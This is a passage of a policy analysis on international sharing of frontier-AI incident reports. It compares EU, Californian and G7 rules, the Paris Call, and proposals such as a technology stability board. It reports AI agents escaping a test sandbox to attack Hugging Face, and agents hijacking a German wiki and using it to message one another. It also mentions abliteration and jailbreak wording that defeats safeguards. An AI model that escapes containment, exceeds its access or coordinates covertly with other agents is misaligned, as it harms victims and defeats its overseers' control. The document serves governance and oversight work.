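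Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI has said it learned of the problem only then, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). In another case that year, OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A warning system that waited for the developer's report would have started late in both cases. Victims and researchers therefore also need a way to report incidents, as they have in California, where state law provides a channel for members of the public (California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*).

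The developer's own report still matters, because usually only the developer can see what the model did. Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a way of complying with the AI Act. A signatory's first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's response and its recommendations to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The recommendations are probably the most useful item for another government. A Californian report would give that government very little to act on. It needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the statute text on Counsel Stack.

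Someone then has to decide whether other countries need to know. Gomez, Harré and colleagues tested eight criteria for this decision on ten incidents in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026). The possible labels were "escalate" if countries needed to coordinate, "alert" if others needed information or support, and "discard" if neither applied. They marked five incidents "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard", and the discarded incidents included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The first criterion is whether AI helped to cause the incident, which officials often won't know in the first few days. It would be safer to send a provisional warning and withdraw it later if necessary.

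Before sending a warning, officials need to remove secrets such as customers' data and the exact wording that got a model past its safeguards. The warning still has to name the flawed software so that people can protect it. The G7 could adopt the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code that cybersecurity agencies already use to mark their warnings. Information marked "red" stays with the named recipients, and anyone may pass on information marked "clear".

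The warning could go to one official on call in each capital. That official would tell the banks, hospitals or software firms at risk, which could install a fix or disconnect a system. These organizations could not repair a closed model themselves, so somebody would also have to press the developer to do it. Afterwards, the government that sent the warning should tell the others whether the repair worked. Under the EU code, companies similarly update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident, but those reports go only to European authorities.

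France never said whether it wanted urgent warnings or a shared record to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions of such a system. An urgent warning can be two sentences long and partly wrong, while a record for learning needs a proper investigation. The October statement mentions serious, fast-moving events, so France was probably thinking mostly of warnings.

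### What developers must report

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The same |
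| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Usually a national authority |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

#### The EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, so a near miss doesn't count. The results that qualify are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The July 2026 text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps this definition.

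act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty in Article 55 to report "without undue delay", which leaves plenty of room for argument. The code of practice gives signatories actual numbers:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
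- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The deadline for reporting a break-in is shorter than for a death, perhaps because a break-in can spread to other systems while officials wait. The deadline runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. Since August 2026, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's global yearly turnover, whichever is higher, TNW reported.

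Article 73 covers AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. It matters less here, partly because the EU has postponed the obligations for many such systems until December 2027. The table's deadlines for Article 73 come only from a practical guide, *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. Some providers must now report to the AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

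The biggest weakness of the EU rules is how they treat unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and lawyers disagreed about what this means when a model escapes from a test and attacks a real company. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future attacks may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack in any case.

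None of the code's deadlines clearly applied to the wiki case, because nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The incident took place in the spring, and OpenAI did file a report, but the Commission would not disclose when.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The Commission would already have had this information if the reporting rules were working well.

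#### California and the other G7 countries

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets a much higher threshold. Three of its four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm. One of these covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the California State Assembly describes as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

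Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face attack qualifies as a reportable incident under California's law. Nobody was injured, the financial damage was limited, and it isn't clear that the agents tried to hide what they were doing. New York and Illinois use the same definition in their laws, which have the same gap. The EU and Californian rules differ most clearly on stolen model weights. A signatory to the EU code has five days to report a theft, but a Californian developer may never have to report one that leads to no harm.

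California's 15-day reporting period starts when the incident is discovered, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The 24-hour deadline applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

US federal law does not appear to require anyone to report AI incidents as such, and the bills before Congress in early December had not become law. Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada do not seem to require frontier developers to report them either. Rules on cyberattacks, stolen personal data or banking may still require a victim to tell its own government, but that report might not mention an AI model.

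#### Passing a report on

California may share a report with its legislature, its governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It has no duty to tell foreign governments, and they could not get the report through a public-records request because SB 53 exempts it. They can expect an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 (Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*), but that is far too late for a warning.

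The EU has more freedom. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with authorities in countries outside the EU, provided they have a confidentiality arrangement. It does not require them to share anything, but a G7 confidentiality agreement could make a real difference to what Japan, Canada and Britain can learn.

### The OECD's incident work

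The OECD runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports, and has developed a common framework for reporting them. It distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD found that laws and databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents and whether an incident requires actual harm, so this distinction helps.

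The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on Article 73 that it was trying to align its incident reporting with the OECD framework wherever possible. All G7 countries are OECD members, so the framework is an obvious starting point for a common form. If a German and a Japanese official filled in the same fields, they could at least tell whether they were looking at the same event.

The Monitor can't give early warning because it lists incidents only after journalists have written about them. It won't include an unreported weakness in banking software, for example. It is much better for studying which kinds of harm are becoming more common.

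### Why the Hiroshima reports are not warnings

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework collects companies' accounts of how they manage risk. Its questions follow the 11 actions in the G7's code of conduct for developers and cover topics including how the company handles incident reporting, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

Nineteen organisations answered in the first round in April 2025. More joined later, and the OECD analysed 25 reports from that round. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, designed to attract more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). By 2 October, 31 organisations had published answers to it. 春夏冬 points out that seven were Japanese, the same number as in April 2025, so the increase came from other countries.

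A developer could accurately answer in May that it has a monitoring team and a clear procedure for emergencies while its agents are taking over somebody's wiki. Governments would not learn about the wiki from that answer, because the question was about the procedure. Companies also submit their reports whenever they are ready, and the OECD publishes them. But a warning about an unfixed flaw needs a tight deadline and a short list of readers.

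The reports could still help a warning system modestly by showing which developers claim to have someone who handles emergencies. A future version could also include a request that each company give governments a confidential contact. More participation by small firms would help less, since the most dangerous incidents are likely to involve a few large developers.

The G7 digital ministers' May declaration praises the revised framework but does not commit any company or government to warn another.

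### A hypothetical attack on two banks

In this invented example, a criminal bypasses a released model's safeguards and uses the model to find a flaw in payment software. The model's developer is based in California, sells the model in Europe and Japan, and has signed the EU code. Losses total $40 million, and nobody is hurt.

- Day 0: The criminal breaks into a German bank.
- Day 3: The German bank notices.
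- Day 4: The developer finds out that its model was involved.
- Day 8: The criminal uses the same flaw to break into a Japanese bank.

| Who might need to know | Is there a duty to tell them? | Latest day |
|---|---|---|
| The German bank's supervisor | Yes, for the bank, if the attack counts as major under EU financial rules | Day 4 |
| The EU AI Office | Yes, for the developer, if it treats the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach | Day 9 |
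| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion | None |
| The US government | No AI-specific duty | None |
| The Japanese government, before day 8 | No duty for the developer, the EU or the United States | None |

The Japanese bank can go without warning even if everyone obeys the law, because the report to the AI Office isn't due until the day after the second attack. If the first attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would have had to report by day 6. That would have left two days to warn Tokyo, but nobody would have been required to do so.

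A G7 promise to pass on reports within 24 hours would not solve this on its own, because the AI Office might have nothing to pass on until day 9. The German supervisor knows about the break-in by day 4 and could contact Tokyo sooner, through the G7's group of financial cyber experts. But it may not know that the criminal used a model to find the flaw, or that the same model could find more flaws. The developer knows about the model but perhaps not which bank software is exposed, so the best warning would combine information from both.

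For that, the developer would need to send a short first notice much sooner than the code requires, perhaps within a day. The AI Office would have it on day 5 and Tokyo on day 6. Japanese banks would then have two days to take the affected system offline or watch it closely, even without a permanent fix.

If the attacker had been an unreleased model that escaped from a test, as in July, the developer could also argue that it had no duty to tell the AI Office.

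### Lessons from disease, finance and aviation

Under the World Health Organization's rules, countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza, without waiting for proof that the outbreak will be severe. Gomez and colleagues applied the same idea to AI. In their scheme, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control trigger immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been harmed. A similar G7 list could be very short and would cover the cases where current laws are slowest.

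The EU's rules on digital resilience in finance require firms to group computer failures with the same root cause when they judge how serious they are. SB 53 has no such provision. The possibility that minor incidents share a cause may be the best argument for sharing reports between governments. Seven countries could each see one minor attack and ignore it, and only someone with all seven reports would notice that the same model was used in all of them.

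Aviation has a useful rule that investigators examine near misses without trying to assign blame. The EU code takes a small step in this direction by not treating a signatory's report as an admission of wrongdoing. But developers will probably remain cautious as long as the office that receives their reports can also fine them.

The comparison with disease works well for choosing what to report, but less well for finding out what happened. A health ministry can test a sample from a patient, but the best evidence about an incident involving a closed AI model is often in the logs of a private company in another country, which may regard it as a trade secret. "Smallpox" is also a much clearer trigger than "loss of control". After the Hugging Face attack, experts could still argue about whether the agents had deceived anyone or had just used every available means to finish the test.

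Warnings between cybersecurity agencies are closer to what the G7 needs, because the agencies already handle secret information about flaws in commercial products. Users can usually fix those flaws by installing a software update. If a closed model is dangerous, users can protect their own systems, but only the developer can change the model. The agencies would also be the wrong bodies to judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen was dangerous.

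### Could the G7 agree on this without joint testing?

G7 governments could probably agree to share information about AI incidents if the agreement were short. They would need a few triggers for warnings, a contact in each capital, a time limit and rules on who may read a warning. They wouldn't need access to model weights, secure test sites or agreed pass marks. Neither of the White House's objections would be a strong argument against such an agreement.

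The State Department's interest in "real-world harms" and the November text on satellite and network accidents suggest that Washington could accept sharing information about incidents. Incidents are also less political than predictions, because the damage has already happened. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that attacks like the one on Hugging Face are often international and likely to recur. According to the Élysée, the signatories of the Paris Call want "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting.

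The June dispute over Fable 5 is a reason for doubt. Under even a modest agreement, the US government might have had to tell the other six G7 governments about the weakness in the model's safeguards within a day or two, when it had not yet published its own order. An administration that wants to keep control of American models might agree to share information about attacks that have already happened, but not about weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. That would still be a gain, though a much smaller one.

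Without joint testing, the other governments would also have to take most warnings on trust. They could not check whether a safeguard worked after the developer repaired it, and they would usually learn of a problem only after someone had encountered it. If France had to choose, incident sharing would still be the better place to start. It is cheaper, and a government that has received several accurate warnings from a partner has some reason to trust that partner's test results later.

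If the United States stayed out, the other six G7 members would lose the government most likely to see American models before release, along with whatever its intelligence agencies know about who is misusing those models. They would also lose the partner best able to make a developer act very quickly. They would find it hardest to learn about incidents involving unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face attack.

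The six would still have some incident reports to work from, however, because American developers that sell their models in Europe have to report serious incidents to the AI Office whether or not Washington joins a G7 group. With a confidentiality arrangement under Article 78(5), the Commission could share what it learns with Japan, Canada and Britain. The Europeans mostly have to ask for access in joint testing, but they have incident information to offer. Arnold and Llerena argue that the AI Office's reports could also be useful to American public safety and cybersecurity, which would give Washington a reason to take part. However, the Commission still has to ask companies how many incidents there have been, which makes the offer less attractive.

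## Other forums for the same work

Among the other forums where governments were discussing frontier AI in late 2026, the Paris Call came closest to the French plan. Its signatories promised to work on shared testing methods and early warnings, but the United States did not sign. The UN and the G20 include the United States, but they also include China and Russia, whose membership makes it harder to reach agreement or keep a warning secret.

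| Forum | Part of the French plan it could carry | Who is in it | What it obliges them to do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Warnings and common testing methods | Nine governments and nine companies on 10 November | Nothing legally binding | The US, Google, Meta and any deadline |
| EU | Incident reports and tests of models on sale | 27 countries, including France, Germany and Italy | Obey the AI Act | Much power over unreleased American models |
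| Technology stability board | Testing before release | Nobody as of 22 September | Nothing yet | A mandate and members |
| UN | A minimum standard for all countries | Almost every country | Nothing specific to frontier models | Speed and confidentiality |
| G20 in 2027 | Standards for testing and reporting | The US, China and most other large economies | Keep political promises | American and Chinese agreement |

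### The Paris Call

#### Who signed

President Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and by video on 9 November, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The first list of signatories, from the Prime Minister of Canada, had six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies on it were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation.

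The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, without giving a reason.

By 10 November, France, Canada, Japan and the UK had signed, making four of the seven G7 countries. Germany, Italy and the EU had not. Le Hénanff had implied that six members were ready to make a joint statement on AI safety, so the German and Italian absences are a little surprising. They may have preferred to act through the EU, or just been slow.

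The signatories agreed that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". France had made much the same point in the October chair's statement, but only on behalf of its presidency. Three other G7 governments had now endorsed that point.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, Stanciuc reported. Neither did Google, Meta, China or any Chinese company, so Macron overstated the result when he wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone". The missing signatures weaken the part about open-weight models, which Meta and several Chinese companies have released. In that part, signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

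#### What they promised on testing

Governments, researchers and developers promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and stress-test results. These steps would help governments compare results, which was a weakness of the International Network's joint exercises, but would be of little use for confidential warnings about unreleased models.

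The developers separately promised to support tests by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished. A company that complied with such a request could plausibly argue that it was following an existing arrangement and so had kept its promise.

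In another, much tougher-sounding passage, all signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, and to independent evaluation by third parties. Because a company can only comply with standards that exist, the promise has more force in the EU, which has a law on frontier models, than in a country whose government relies on voluntary agreements.

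Developers also promised to have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is one of the more useful commitments because it covers the period before release, which the EU rules handle badly. The July incident at Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal test.

#### What they promised on warnings

The signatories describe rapid alert systems as "essential" and want to build them on existing incident-response arrangements. The systems would share information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and warning signs of serious harm. Information could pass between governments, between companies, or between the two. This range of events is broader than the EU's legal definition of a serious incident, which excludes near misses.

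The commitment is weaker than its introduction. Signatories "recognize the value" of aligning how they classify incidents, and of studying the case for a cooperation mechanism and its scope. The high-level group would have been such a mechanism. Five days after Le Hénanff told the Senate of the failure, France had persuaded a different set of governments to agree that the idea was worth studying, but not to adopt it.

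Governments' one firmer promise was to offer secure channels for employees and others to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. In two of the 2026 incidents, a victim or outside researchers raised the alarm, so more ways to report are worth having.

#### The criticism from CeSIA

The French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and the text supports that complaint. It sets no common limit on risk, such as how much help with biological weapons a model could give before every developer would withhold it. It includes no deadline and no penalty for breaking a promise. It also doesn't schedule another meeting or say who will run the repository.

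A declaration with penalties would probably have had far fewer signatures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publicly endorsed outside testing and shutdown mechanisms, and journalists and legislators can now ask them what they have done about it. The wording also seems to have become slightly stronger on the day. The Canadian copy lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Élysée copy adds "verification".

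A useful test of the Paris Call would be whether its governments exchange the names of officials who can receive an urgent warning. They could do this within days, without a new institution or American consent. Publishing a first set of comparable test results would also be a good sign, but would take longer.

### What "as Europeans" could mean

Le Hénanff told the senators that the Europeans would continue among themselves. The Greek report of the hearing does not describe a plan, so readers can only infer what she meant.

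She most likely had the EU's AI Office in mind, at least in part. The Office can demand documents and evaluate models, and the AI Act also gives the Commission some early notice. Under Article 52, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which can be before the model is finished. Officials then know there is a model to ask about, though the notice doesn't give them access to it.

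Joint work by national institutes would be difficult inside the EU because France is the only EU country with its own body in the International Network. A European group of institutes would start as little more than France's INESIA and the EU's AI Office, unless it also included Britain.

She could also have meant something new, such as the Paris Call, a declaration the French government must already have been preparing when she spoke. "Europeans" might include Britain and Norway, which are outside the EU and signed the declaration the following week. But Canada and Bahrain were among the first signatories, so it would be odd to call it a European project.

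Of the forums discussed here, only the EU's AI Office is backed by enforceable duties on frontier developers. Those duties are much better suited to sharing information about incidents than to testing American models that are not yet on sale in Europe.

In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book on Google DeepMind, takes a more sceptical view. He argues for urgent regulation but expects that Europe will have to follow the American lead. He is probably right about unreleased models, because a company can respond to strict European demands by launching later in Europe, which would leave European officials the last to see the model. Europe has more room to lead on incidents because its reporting rules don't depend on Washington.

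Another limit of the European route is that it leaves out Britain, Canada and Japan, the three countries that joined France in the Paris Call. France is thus the only one of the six that belongs to both forums, and a warning from one to the other might well have to go through France.

### Canada's technology stability board

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, suggested in mid-September that the world could use a body for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board. By then, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic had claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the heads of some of the largest companies had called for slower development.

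The Canadian Press reported that the board Evan Solomon described on 22 September would evaluate models before release. The longer French version, *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme*, added that the aim was to ensure models were fit for purpose. It also said that nobody had yet announced or set up such a body.

The best later evidence on whether Canada won firm support for a technology stability board is indirect. The Paris Call did not mention a board when Canada signed it in November. It listed the Hiroshima process, the Évian meeting and several other efforts as groundwork, and left open whether a new mechanism would help. If Canada had won firm support by then, the text would probably have mentioned the board.

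#### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G7 created the Financial Stability Board's predecessor in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a forum where finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information. In 2009, after the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 gave it more members, a broader mandate and its present name. It now covers 24 countries and territories, including China and all the G7 countries, plus the EU, and has a small secretariat in Basel, Switzerland.

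The board takes decisions by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations. It works roughly like this:

1. Members look for weaknesses in the financial system and agree on a standard or recommendation to deal with them.
2. Each government applies the standard through its own laws and regulators.
3. Experts from other members review what it has done.
4. The board publishes the review and reports on progress to the G20.

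A government that falls behind is embarrassed in front of its peers, and investors may start to doubt its banks. The board also publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. For each bank on the list, regulators from its home country and the main foreign countries where it operates meet in a crisis management group to plan for its failure and share confidential information.

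#### Would peer pressure work on AI?

Carney's comparison and Solomon's description don't quite match. The Financial Stability Board leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. An AI board that copied it closely would check whether governments were testing models properly and leave the testing to them. A board that tested models itself would need the staff, secure sites and access that are so difficult to arrange for joint testing.

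Even a faithful copy of the international system for bank supervision would be weaker for AI. Bank supervisors can demand a bank's records, whereas most G7 testing bodies rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily. Supervisors can also compare banks using figures such as capital ratios, but there is no equivalent measure of how dangerous a model is. Large banks are spread across America, Europe and Asia, so each major government supervises some, worries about others, and has a reason to cooperate. The leading AI developers are mostly American, so a critical review of Italy's rules for frontier developers would change almost nothing, and a critical review of the American rules would need American consent.

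Speed is a further problem. A peer review takes months, and a developer can release several models in that time.

Peer pressure also fails in finance when a member has strong reasons to resist. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for bank capital, judged that the EU's rules were "materially non-compliant". The EU kept some of the main exceptions anyway.

The method would suit one part of the French plan quite well. If governments agreed to pass on reports of serious incidents within 24 hours, a board could publish how long each government took without revealing the reports' contents. The measure is simple, every government would both send and receive reports, and a slow government would look bad. The crisis management groups are also worth copying, with American officials as the home authority for OpenAI and the other six governments as hosts. But this version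 needs the United States even more than the French group did.

For risks to banks, governments could use the Financial Stability Board, which already exists and includes the United States. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, which Finlay (2026) wrote with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, had already warned G20 finance ministers about AI. Many financial institutions depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so an attacker who finds one weakness can use it widely. But the board has no expertise in pathogens or loss of control.

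### The UN Secretary-General's call

On 23 November António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, the same day as the French G7 presidency, so his successor will have to hold governments to the late November 2027 deadline.

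The UN had already done some preparatory work at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought companies, civil society groups and 170 countries to Geneva in July. An independent scientific panel presented its first assessment of AI there. The next Dialogue is due in May 2027.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, who led the work on safe AI in Geneva, want developers to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They accept that the UN has limits, but suggest steps it could take straight away. They want the scientific panel to have a formal way to feed its evidence into the negotiations, and the UN to write a common minimum standard based on existing texts such as the OECD principles and the G7's Hiroshima code. They also propose a trust fund to pay for poorer countries to attend, and suggest that a small group of countries could try out shared rules and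 publish what they learn.

These are sensible ideas, but they would replace little of the French group's work. A UN standard could define a decent test, but it would not give governments a model to test, and no one would send a secret warning about unpatched banking software to 170 countries. The UN's advantage is that it reaches countries that use frontier models without having a say over them.

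Political support for some kind of action was broad by the autumn. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France had not signed, according to the headline, but may have joined later. The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September. The United States and China can each veto Council action, but if they agreed, the Council could act with real authority.

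A binding framework within a year would be extremely fast by UN standards. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that quick progress on global rules might become politically possible only after a crisis. The alarming incidents of 2026 have led to many meetings and declarations, but they evidently haven't been a big enough crisis to make that progress possible.

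### Britain's G20 presidency in 2027

Britain has the most developed plan for 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, named after the city where he will host the leaders. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Politico story, reported that he had been presenting Britain as an honest broker since September.

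He set out the details on 30 November, days after a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry that he said AI tools had probably helped to carry out. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four "guardrails":

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in;
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly;
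- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third cover most of what Le Hénanff wanted her group to do. Burnham also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December, and he offered its expertise to other countries. The offer could be more valuable than the published details to France or Japan, whose institutes have much less experience with unreleased models. It doesn't include the models, which belong to the developers.

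The institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An international standard based on today's methods would therefore need regular revision, and a country could meet it and still have a dangerous model.

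The G20 also works by consensus, so moving the work there would not get around the American refusal and would add more governments that could block an agreement. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Chatham House, 2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board. That looked unlikely in early December, when Washington was about to host a G20 summit and had asked members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

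A compact is easier to accept than a body because governments could sign it without funding a secretariat or agreeing on who runs it. That removes both objections the White House made to the French group. Britain will also be in the chair, so Washington can't keep AI off the agenda as easily as it could in the G7. Because the United States will chair the G7 in the same year, the two governments will have to discuss both agendas.

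Burnham's position at home weakens his case for an international agreement. Britain plans to seek such an agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), and members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight sooner. Other governments may ask why they should promise what Britain doesn't yet require of its own developers. But a domestic law passed first could be harder to change if the G20 settled on something different.

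The other difficulty is that the Manchester summit is not until November 2027, about a year after the French attempt failed. Barker (2026) suggests in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that, judging by Burnham's first four months in office, the timetable could shift dramatically. Even if the date holds, developers will have released many more models by then.

### Should the others go ahead without the United States?

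#### The case for

The six willing G7 members could start sooner in another forum. The Paris Call gained three governments in a day, while France pursued the G7 group at two ministerial meetings without success. The comparison favors the Paris Call because its signatories promised less, but one reluctant member clearly held up the G7.

A common standard is the better argument. If Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU used the same incident form and accepted each other's test results, a developer could do the work once for all of them. Companies, even American ones, might welcome that. Together these are also large markets, so a joint request would be harder for a developer to ignore than one from Ottawa or Tokyo. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued in October that middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but less than the United States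 or China, increasingly see a need to cooperate, and that Britain should help them.

Some developers might take part willingly. At the Évian lunch in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an international forum on testing, Constantin reported. OpenAI signed the Paris Call in November. It is unclear whether the company would give such a forum its unreleased models against Washington's wishes.

#### The case against

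The six would have few leading models to test before release, and the most serious warnings may concern systems that only American officials and the developers have seen.

Going ahead could even make access worse. If Britain joined a group the White House had rejected and shared its findings with other members, the administration could ask American companies to withhold new models from British testers, as it did in September. Britain therefore has more to offer such a group than any other member, but it also risks losing the most. This may explain why it has put its effort into the G20, where it can present itself as a broker.

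The objection that a new group would duplicate existing work is stronger now than it was in October. The Paris Call signatories want a common framework, Britain is writing standards for the G20, the UN's co-leads want a minimum standard, and the EU already has a code of practice. The International Network also works on methods. Another standard from a new group would mostly add to what developers have to read. Chan and Alden, of the think tank LSE IDEAS, warn that competing regimes led by the G7 and by China could split standards. Standards would also split within the G7 if the other six members had different rules from the United States.

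A group without the United States seems worth having for sharing incident reports, but not for testing unreleased models. Sharing reports needs little money, and the other six G7 members have some to exchange. They could do this without forming a new group. France, Britain, Canada and Japan could name contact officials under the Paris Call, and the Commission could bring in Germany and Italy. They could keep a place open for an American official, who could start receiving warnings before Washington had agreed to send any.
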